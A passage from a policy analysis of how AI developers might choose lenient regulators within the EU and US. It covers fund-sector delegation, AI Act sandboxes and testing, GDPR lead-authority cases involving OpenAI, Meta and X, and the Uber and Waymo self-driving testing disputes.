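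The Central Bank was assessing its own supervision as well as the companies, and funds are a major Irish industry. Simmons & Simmons' *Central Bank of Ireland reviews delegation in the funds sector* (2026) describes the review as a positive signal for Ireland's position as a fund domicile. The broadly favourable conclusion is still credible, because the review named specific failings and its visits covered companies with 40% of the industry's assets.

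Defenders of delegation can also point out that funds have rarely failed. LuxAlpha and a related fund together lost about $1.7 billion, about 0.02% of what Luxembourg funds hold today. But good oversight is only one possible reason for this record. A fund's assets are legally separate from its manager's, so savers keep their shares if the manager goes bankrupt, and UCITS must spread their investments. The low failure rate is therefore better evidence about funds with these protections than about delegation in general.

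### A licensed AI company with its engineers abroad

If a future law let an AI developer serve the whole single market with one state's licence, the developer of the bank-account agent could set up a company with twelve employees in a small member state. Its engineers and the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to release would stay in San Francisco, and the model would run on servers in Oregon. If the agent started paying the wrong people, the supervisor would call the local company, whose employees would have to ask their colleagues in San Francisco what happened.

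The developer might have good reasons for this arrangement. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and splitting them among national offices could make the testing worse. The supervisor would not need the engineers to move. Fund supervision suggests what it would need instead:

- **Someone local who can say no.** At least one person in the home state should be able to block or halt a release. Records of past decisions would show whether this person analyses the evidence or just signs what headquarters sends, as in ESMA's test for investment advice.
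- **The model that people actually use.** The supervisor should be able to test it and later confirm that the developer has not replaced it with a different version. LuxAlpha shows the danger of accepting a company's own confirmation.
- **Original records.** Test results, incident reports and logs should come straight from the developer's systems, including results that the local office never received.
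- **The people and premises abroad.** A contract can promise access to the engineers, but the supervisor may also need help from the American authorities.
- **A working off-switch.** The local company should be able to stop the service in every state that the licence covers without waiting for San Francisco.
- **Money within reach.** Capital or insurance in the home state would let victims collect compensation without suing in California.
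- **A plan for losing the model.** The local company should know how to close the service safely if its parent withdraws the model or the American government orders it to.

The last item would be harder for an AI company than for a fund. A management company can dismiss its New York manager and hire another to manage the same shares. The local AI company has only its parent's model, and a competitor's model would be a different product that needed testing from the start. During the Fable 5 shutdown, a local licence would not have kept the model running.

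The AI industry also has no established equivalent of the depositary. An independent company could keep a secure record of the approved version and check that the developer was still using it. If the company were liable for missing a change, it would have a reason to check carefully. But its checks could not show whether the model should have been approved.

A minimum number of local staff would be much easier to enforce than the items on this list, but also much easier to satisfy. Two full-time salaries would add almost nothing to a frontier developer's cost of moving, so they would hardly affect its choice of state. Smaller developers might hire a local company that already has the staff. When the original AIFMD required real operations in the EU, many American managers set up their own companies there, but Simmons & Simmons report that the cost increasingly led managers to hire independent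 management companies that already had a licence. If AI developers did the same, one local company might be responsible for the models of several competitors, and its supervisor would have to check whether its staff understood any of the models well enough to refuse a release.

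## Testing and launching inside the European Union under the AI Act

The AI Act does not license frontier developers, so no member state can offer them the kind of passport that Cypriot brokers use. Developers still deal with national authorities when they join a sandbox or test a product on the public, and with private assessors when they have certain systems certified. Some decisions moved from national authorities to Brussels on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force. A developer can gain from shopping at any step only if it can choose who decides and the decision also helps it in other member states.

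### Models

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as large language models, from the systems that companies build on them, such as a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants.

A developer can offer a model in the EU without prior approval, but must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for developers of the most capable models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. These developers must notify the Commission, test for serious dangers and reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

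The preamble to the Omnibus (EUR-Lex) confirms that the Commission alone supervises these duties, through its AI Office. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state, but its choice of state does not change who supervises it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the rules for models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first real test of the Commission's powers to October. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

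A single supervisor prevents jurisdiction shopping but can still have the weaknesses ESMA found in Cyprus. If the AI Office had too few experts, the shortage would affect supervision of every frontier model in 27 countries, and no better-staffed authority could take over. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the Office, but only as far as the EU's budget procedure allows.

### Systems built on the developer's own model

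The AI Office also supervises many of the products that frontier developers build themselves. Under Article 75(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 75*, it has exclusive competence over a system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. National authorities keep some of these systems:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, cars and machinery
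- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office is also responsible for any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever developed the model. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as very large when at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month.

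The Omnibus extended the AI Office's competence to companies in the same business group. If the rule had covered only a single company, a developer could have moved its recruitment agent into a subsidiary and argued that national authorities should supervise it. A developer can now get a different supervisor only by letting an independent firm build and sell the product, which would mean giving up control and part of the revenue.

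The Office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The inspections cover only premises in the EU, so they would not reach engineers in San Francisco. However, the Office can also order a developer to provide access to a system and explain how it works. A supervisor of the small local company imagined earlier would need a similar power.

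The member state where the developer or its representative is based has a minor role. The AI Office informs that state's authority about serious incidents and sends it copies of the Office's requests to the developer. That national authority is the closest thing a frontier developer has to a home authority, but it cannot give the developer permission to sell anything.

### Systems built by other firms

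When a small firm builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model, national market surveillance authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office continues to supervise the model. Each authority is responsible for its own territory, so the firm's registered office does not determine its supervisor in the way it does for an online broker. National authorities also supervise the employers that use the agent, even if a frontier developer made it.

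The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. From 2 December 2027, providers of recruitment systems will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible before they launch. Each provider will check its own compliance, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. The declaration will be valid in every member state without approval from any authority.

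The provider will assess its own compliance at this step, so it will have no reason to look for a lenient authority. How well the rules protect job applicants will depend on whether authorities check the declarations later.

Until then, a developer may gain more from choosing an early launch date than from choosing a country. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk uses by sixteen months, and for AI in regulated products until August 2028. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. An AI recruitment agent may lose this exemption quickly because developers often replace the underlying model. But a firm could also avoid the rules by leaving an old version unchanged, which would give its customers an outdated product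 and less protection.

### How a sandbox works

Every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or shared with other states. The Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission adopted common rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Regulation 2026/2487. *KI-forordningen* (2026), from Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, reproduces the Commission's explanation of the rules.

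Any provider covered by the Act should be able to apply to a regulatory sandbox if it meets the conditions, so a Danish firm could presumably apply in Malta. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the authority must answer within three months. It considers how novel the system is, whether the law is unclear, what officials could learn and how the project would benefit the public. It can also consider its own capacity, focus on particular sectors and add criteria that reflect national priorities, if it can justify them.

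Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing. Larger firms may have to pay, but the authority can charge no more than its costs. It therefore can't profit from attracting foreign developers, although its government might still hope for jobs and investment.

The firm and the sandbox authority agree on a plan that sets out what the firm will test, how, for how long and with which safeguards. The plan also covers any test on the public. Data-protection authorities take part when the project uses personal data. The sandbox authority can stop the test if the firm cannot adequately reduce a serious risk.

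A firm that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face fines under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. If authorities responsible for other laws also took part and gave guidance, it does not face fines under those laws either. The firm must still compensate anyone it harms.

When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report describing the project and its results, and the firm can ask for written proof of what it did successfully. According to the law as quoted by Prighter, a compliance company, other authorities and certifiers must take these documents "positively into account" and use them to speed up their own assessment to a reasonable extent. But under the November rules, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval or create a presumption that the system complies with the Act.

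Under Article 58, participation in any national sandbox has "the same legal effects across the Union". This is a limited form of mutual recognition. The German authority must treat an exit report from Malta like one from Germany, but it can still conclude that the product breaks the law. In the earlier formula, a sandbox would not increase *s*, the share of the market that an approval opens, but it could reduce later compliance costs and delays.

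The protection from fines could be worth more. Article 57 stops "the authorities" from imposing them, without limiting this to the authority running the sandbox. A firm that follows a lenient authority's bad advice in good faith may therefore be safe from fines in other states for its conduct during the project, though the protection would not cover later sales.

Frontier developers have less choice of sandbox than small firms. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, and the preamble says that this sandbox should not overlap with national ones. The law firm CMS described the original proposal as creating an EU sandbox from 2028, but the final law neither requires one nor sets a date. A frontier developer with its own recruitment agent might have no sandbox to join until the Office opens one, and smaller firms would then have priority.

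### Would developers choose lenient sandboxes?

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* predicts that some developers will favour less strict sandboxes, but it predates the common rules. The Commission wanted to prevent differences in strictness between sandboxes. In its December 2025 draft, it already insisted on consistent implementation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Under the final version, authorities should use the same criteria and templates and change the templates only where strictly necessary.

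These rules will make applications more alike, but officials will still have to judge how much risk to allow. American bank examiners graded the same banks differently despite using the same scale. Two sandbox authorities could likewise fill in the same template and disagree about whether a recruitment agent needs a human to review every rejection.

It is too early to tell whether developers will shop in this way. Many sandboxes do not have to open for another eight months, and the common rules are less than a month old. Even then, evidence could be hard to get because an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A lenient authority and a firm that benefited from its leniency would have little reason to publish an embarrassing report. The Commission could still learn a lot by recording where applicants are based, which authorities rejected them before and what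 happened to their products later.

Some developers may not want to join a sandbox. Three months is a long time to wait for a place in a scheme that does not end in approval, particularly for a company that expects to replace its model within the year. A sandbox will probably be most useful to a small firm that doesn't know how the law applies to its product and cannot afford much legal advice.

States may have more freedom to compete through sandboxes for other laws. On 4 December 2026 EU governments agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these sandboxes can temporarily exempt firms from legal requirements, whereas an AI Act sandbox protects firms from fines without suspending the Act. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes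 the Commission's proposal for the principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles are not binding, so they would do little to stop a state from using generous exemptions to attract firms.

### Testing on the public outside a sandbox

*Article 60*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also allows a developer to test a high-risk system on the public without joining a sandbox. The developer must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the state where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved in states whose law allows silent approval. In other states, the developer must wait for authorisation.

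The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The developer must register the test and have an office or a legal representative in the EU. People must give informed consent before they take part, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*. They can withdraw at any time, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For example, if an AI recruitment agent wrongly rejected an applicant during a test, the employer would have to be able to put the applicant back on the list.

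Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) includes education, biometrics and employment among its examples. The Omnibus added AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The new testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

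Under Article 60, a developer can shop among member states by choosing whose residents to test on, but an approval from Portugal does not let it test in Poland. The developer can use the results elsewhere, so testing in a lenient state can help it collect evidence sooner.

The approving state also has more reason to be careful than the small licensing state in the earlier ten-state example, because the people in an Article 60 test are mostly its own residents. The state would bear most of the harm from a bad test, while developers and users everywhere might benefit from the results, so it may perhaps be too careful.

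Silent approval could weaken this incentive in states whose law provides for it. If an authority there has more plans than its staff can read in 30 days, some may be approved by default. A developer seeking easy approval could then look for an understaffed authority instead of a lenient one. CySEC's shortage of supervisors shows how this could happen in a small state that suddenly becomes popular. A state can avoid the problem by leaving silent approval out of its law.

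Cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery come under a separate rule, Article 60a. Each member state can decide whether to allow public tests of high-risk AI in these products and write its own framework for the tests. The state must notify the Commission first, and the developer and the authority must agree on a testing plan. A company with a new warehouse robot could compare these frameworks and start testing in the state with the easiest one. As with Article 60, permission to test would not allow the company to sell the robot.

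The bank-account agent from the first example may not need approval from an AI authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy, but not making payments for them. If the agent does not fall under another entry, Article 60 does not apply to it. Its developer may still need a licence under EU payment law, and that licence includes a passport to operate in other member states. The developer could then shop for a jurisdiction under financial law, even though it would not need approval under the AI Act.

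### Private assessors and the PIP implants

A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to certify products under EU law. Among the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need certification by one, and their providers can sometimes assess their own systems instead if they follow official standards. AI in a medical device or another regulated product needs certification by a notified body if the law for that product requires it.

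The provider can normally choose any notified body designated for its type of product, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU, so certification is easier to shop for than a sandbox. The provider also pays the notified body, which may fear losing customers if it becomes known as strict. American bank supervisors similarly lose fees when a bank changes its charter.

The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality controls. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. During those years it neither tested the implants nor examined the company's business records. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. French inspectors discovered the fraud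 in 2010, by which time about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants.

In a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court said that whether patients could claim compensation depended on national law. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

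The PIP case shows how one assessor's mistake can affect patients in every country that accepts its certificates. It does not prove that manufacturers choose lenient assessors, because the company hid the industrial silicone during inspections, and a stricter body that announced its visits might have missed it too. An AI developer could similarly give its assessor a safer version of a system than the one it sells, so the assessor would need to test the version that customers use, preferably without warning.

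A 2012 investigation provides more direct evidence that shopping for a notified body can work. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese company with a new artificial hip. They had invented the product and given it dangerous flaws similar to those of recalled hips. They approached several notified bodies and found one in Slovakia that was prepared to approve the design. This was a single investigation under older rules, so it doesn't show how common such leniency was, but a manufacturer needs only one lenient assessor.

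The Omnibus removes this choice of assessor for systems under the AI Office's supervision. If a frontier developer builds a facial-recognition system that needs outside certification, it must apply to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it does the job badly. The developer still pays for the assessment but can't choose a more lenient assessor. A small firm that builds the same kind of system on someone else's model can still choose its own.

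The change does not cover AI in medical devices and other regulated products, which the AI Office does not supervise. Notified bodies that already certify such products may assess the AI in them if they were found to be independent and competent when they received their existing designation. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but a body experienced in testing lifts, for example, may not yet know much about testing AI.

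### A recruitment agent in three member states

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco has built a recruitment agent on its own model. A small firm in Lisbon has built a similar agent and pays the developer to use the same model. Both want to test their agents on job applicants in Portugal, Ireland and Poland, and to launch them across the EU in 2028.

| Decision | Frontier developer's agent | Small firm's agent |
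|---|---|---|
| Supervising the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Admission to a sandbox | AI Office, if it opens one | Any national authority that accepts the firm |
| Approving a test outside a sandbox | Probably the AI Office | Portuguese, Irish and Polish authorities separately |
| Checking the agent before launch | The developer itself | The firm itself |
| Supervising the agent after launch | AI Office | National authorities, each in its own country |
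| Supervising employers that use it | National authorities | National authorities |

It is unclear who must approve the frontier developer's test. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and exclusive competence over the agent, which suggests that the developer needs its approval. However, Article 60 refers to the authority in the member state where the test takes place, and its rule for when an authority does not reply depends on national law. One approval from the AI Office could cover all three countries, but if the national authorities decide, the developer needs approval from each. It would be sensible for the developer to ask the Office before recruiting any applicants.

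The small firm has to deal with three authorities unless it joins a sandbox. Suppose the Portuguese authority approves the plan, the Irish one does not answer within 30 days, and the Polish one refuses because the agent ranks older applicants too low. The firm can start testing in Portugal, and also in Ireland if Irish law treats silence as approval, but not in Poland.

A Portuguese sandbox would give the firm free advice and protection from fines. Other states must recognise that the firm took part, but the Act does not clearly allow the Portuguese authority to approve a test on people in Poland. The two authorities could cooperate or set up a joint sandbox, and Polish officials would then have a say in the plan.

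Six months later, the firm uses the Portuguese results in its own assessment, decides that the agent complies with the Act and launches it throughout the EU. It does not need permission from the Polish authority, which refused the test, because a refusal under Article 60 applies only to testing.

The Polish authority can investigate the agent once Polish employers start using it. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model from the developer, the AI Office must provide whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office would supervise the agent instead if LinkedIn, a designated very large platform, built it into its service.

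## Choosing a data-protection regulator for an AI chatbot

Wherever a frontier developer puts its European company, it answers mainly to the AI Office under the AI Act. It has more choice of regulator under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which applies when a developer trains a model on people's posts or stores their conversations. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and a developer can largely decide which one takes the lead by choosing where to put its European headquarters.

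### The one-stop shop

The GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU. A company with no establishment there answers to the regulators of all 27 member states, plus those of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and each can investigate how it treats local residents. If a company has its main establishment in one of these states, that state's regulator becomes its *lead authority* for anything that affects people in several states, an arrangement called the one-stop shop. The other regulators can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, but they can normally act alone only in local cases, in emergencies or when the lead authority declines a case.

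Under the one-stop shop, as with a passport, one home authority supervises a company's business across the whole market. The company does not need that authority's permission to launch, so in the earlier formula the one-stop shop does not change *s*, the share of the market that an approval opens. It replaces up to thirty investigations with one, and a company could try to lower *P*, its expected penalty, by choosing a lenient regulator.

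In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and can put those decisions into effect. If executives in San Francisco make these decisions, the company has no main establishment in the EU and can't use the one-stop shop on that basis. Like ESMA's tests for letterbox fund managers, this rule requires more than a local address.

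### Italy's case against ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, obtained changes to ChatGPT in about a month, although OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI had launched the chatbot in November 2022, and on 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante was also concerned about false information in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of an age check, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

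The Garante kept investigating and brought formal charges on 26 January 2024. On 15 February OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became its lead authority. The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million that November and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models and had not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator.

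A Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relies on the Board's 2019 opinion. Under that opinion, if a company gains a main or sole establishment in the EU during a case, the regulator must transfer the case to the new lead authority unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante had sent Ireland its evidence on violations it thought were continuing, but had kept the evidence on those it considered finished. The judge rejected this division because it would require regulators to settle part of the substance of a case before knowing who could decide it. Other national regulators had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI.

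*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Italy has lost its power to act, and Ireland, which had no connection with OpenAI at the time, may never have gained power over conduct that ended before February 2024. The article applies the same reasoning to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment a month before the first fine, those regulators would have to give up all their pending cases, and the new lead authority might be unable to continue them.

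It is unclear whether this gap exists. Under the Board's opinion, a transferred case continues under the new lead authority, so the judge presumably expected that Ireland could deal with the earlier conduct. But the judgment does not explain where that power would come from, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for every member state. Until it does, a developer under investigation has a reason to open an EU office before any regulator reaches a decision.

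### OpenAI's reasons for choosing Ireland

OpenAI registered its Irish company six days before the Italian ban, so the ban can't have prompted it to do so. It announced the February change to users in late December, before the formal charges of January 2024, so the charges don't explain the date of the change either. But OpenAI had known since the spring that the Garante was investigating, so it may have hoped that a lead authority would take over the case. PPC Land (2026) argues that the one-stop shop encourages companies to choose slow or overstretched regulators, but notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's intent.

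OpenAI wanted an EU establishment so that it could deal with one regulator, but it could have done that from France or the Netherlands too. Ireland also has low corporate taxes, an English-speaking workforce and many people who have worked at the European headquarters of Google or Meta. Without internal documents in which OpenAI compared regulators, outsiders can't tell how much the DPC's reputation affected the choice.

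### AI cases in Dublin

Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the DPC has become the lead authority for much of the industry. It dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Much of this work takes place before launch, when a company voluntarily shows the DPC its plans and the DPC usually recommends changes. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox".

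**Meta** told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Users had until 26 June to opt out, but Meta paused the plan in mid-June after the DPC intervened with support from Hamburg's regulator (Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*). The DPC then asked the Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board issued that December. Meta revised its notices to users, made it easier to object, and set 27 May 2025 as the new starting date (Goodwin's *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025)), so the intervention delayed training by about eleven months. The DPC also wanted a report from Meta by October on how well the safeguards worked (Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025)).

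**X** had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, when the DPC took the company to Ireland's High Court in August 2024. X suspended the practice within days and made the suspension permanent in September, which ended the case without a fine. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether the training had been lawful. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that the takeover of X by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, may have renewed the regulator's interest.

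The DPC opened a second inquiry in February 2026, after Grok created sexualised images of real people at users' request, including some that appeared to show children. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a published decision by early December 2026, about twenty months after the first began. The DPC got a faster result in November, when X stopped training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*).

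On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several other companies had since dropped similar plans after a few weeks of discussions (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The companies had intended to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after a user connected an email or messaging account. People who had written to that user might not have known that an agent was involved.

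Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can act quickly when it negotiates before a practice becomes established, but its formal inquiries take much longer. Negotiation can protect people sooner than a fine, which comes after the harm. However, outsiders usually see only the agreed result, so they can't judge whether the DPC could have obtained more concessions.

### The case that Ireland is lenient

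Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies have "captured" the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement of the GDPR, though they mention this only in passing and give no examples. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which has brought many complaints against American companies, makes a similar accusation. Critics objected when Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, became one of the regulator's three commissioners in 2025. Her earlier job is a reason to watch for conflicts of interest, but it does not show that any decision was lenient.

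The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million (0.4%), according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). This is weak evidence of leniency, because companies can appeal and don't have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine. Delay also removes only part of a fine's cost. A company that can earn 5% a year on the money and owes no interest saves about a third of the fine's value by paying eight years late. Fines would be a much weaker deterrent if companies often won their appeals.

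The DPC's own delays are harder to defend. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million for misusing location data, after an investigation that began in 2020 (The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026)). Some of the complaints dated from 2018 (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)).

Better evidence comes from cases in which the Board overruled the DPC. A lead authority must show its draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the Board, which decides by a two-thirds majority or, if it can't reach one within two months, by a simple majority. The lead authority must follow the ruling in its final decision.

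| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In these four cases, the DPC proposed fines of at most €86 million, but the final fines came to about €1.64 billion. Those fines make up more than a third of the €4.5 billion, so the DPC can't use the whole total as evidence that it is strict.

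The Board only settles disputes, whereas the American bank examiners alternated on a schedule. Cases in which the other regulators agreed with the DPC never reach the Board, so the table exaggerates how much they usually differ.

The Board and the DPC have disagreed about what the DPC must investigate, as well as about the size of its fines. After complaints against Meta dating from May 2018, the Board ordered the DPC to examine the company's use of sensitive data more fully. The DPC argued that the Board had no power to do this, but the EU's General Court rejected its challenge in January 2025.

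More recent decisions look stricter. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and other regulators did not object to either draft. The TikTok fine was almost half the value of all GDPR fines recorded that year. The DPC may have become tougher under pressure from the Board, or it may have learned what the other regulators would accept. But even a strict decision can be hard to enforce. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

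Regulators outside Ireland are not necessarily stricter, and a company that only wants to avoid fines might do better in Portugal. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases across Europe led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totaling €47,000.

The accusation that the DPC is lenient is best supported by its earlier decisions on Meta's companies, where other regulators examined the same files and demanded much larger penalties. The accusation is weaker for AI, because the DPC delayed Meta's training by almost a year and took X to court. GovAI also found that the GDPR caused most regulatory delays to AI models in Europe, which would be surprising if the DPC let everything through. It is unclear whether the DPC will pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT's launch.

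OpenAI and other frontier developers already have one supervisor for the whole single market, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which they effectively chose by locating their European headquarters in Ireland. The DPC's task is to protect personal data. It could object if the developer of the bank-account agent trained a model on customers' payment records, but it would have no mandate to decide whether the model was too good at hacking into banks' systems.

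## Testing and launching across the American states

The United States is also a single market with many authorities, and one company has openly moved a dangerous test of its cars from a stricter state to a more permissive one. A state can keep cars off its roads more easily than it can keep an AI model off its residents' phones.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee at the wheel ready to take over. California required a permit to test such cars, but Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person was always watching the road. A week later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona, which required no special permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company "with open arms and wide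 open roads".

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever the computer was driving, and the employee at the wheel was looking at her phone.

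The investigators named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly and supervising its test drivers poorly, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. They recommended that Arizona require a safety plan from each developer and have experts review it before any test. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

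Uber chose a more permissive state, but California's rules might not have saved Herzberg. California's testing permit cost $150, and the DMV had invited Uber to apply. The permit required insurance, trained test drivers, and reports of crashes and of times a driver had to take over, but officials didn't test the software themselves. Uber got the permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco, where the same software and driver supervision could have led to a similar crash.

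Arizona's own residents bore most of the risk, unlike those of the small licensing state in the earlier ten-state example, yet Arizona was still lenient. A state that wants jobs and investment may therefore accept a dangerous test even when its own people would suffer most of the harm.

### Waymo's freeway pause

California restricted the driverless cars of another company, Waymo, on 11 November 2026, and this time the company stopped freeway rides in other states too. The order followed an incident in which three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The new order covered testing and ordinary operation on every freeway in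 the state, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

Waymo voluntarily extended the pause nationwide while it evaluated its cars' performance. Despite the Technopolis headline, California did not order a nationwide halt and had no power to do so. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been using freeways in five areas, three of them outside California (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). Its cars continued to use ordinary streets.

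Waymo had good reasons to stop in Phoenix without an order from Arizona. A fault that sent cars into a construction zone in California could do the same in Phoenix, and a crash after California's warning would have been hard to defend in court. Uber's 2016 dispute was over a permit, so it gave Uber no comparable evidence of a fault. Waymo also had an established business in California to protect, whereas Uber had been testing there for a week.

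### Why a model is different

Arizona could offer Uber access to public roads, which California had withheld. The developer of the bank-account agent needs only volunteers with phones. It could recruit ten thousand in Arizona, run the agent on servers in Oregon and watch the results from San Francisco. In most cases no state official would have to approve the test.

A model can also spread much faster than a fleet of cars. Uber had to move each car to Arizona, and officials there could see where it went. A developer can release a model in all fifty states in one afternoon, so a fault that testers missed can affect users everywhere before any state investigates it.

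States could still require a developer to block local users. Sports-betting apps already check which state a customer is in, because betting is legal in only some states. People can disguise their location, but similar checks would keep out most ordinary customers. They would not work for models whose weights can be downloaded.

### Three frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compared the three in June, before Illinois's governor had signed its bill. The think tank AEI published its own comparison in October, after the Illinois bill had become law.

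The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for the most capable models. They address catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties.

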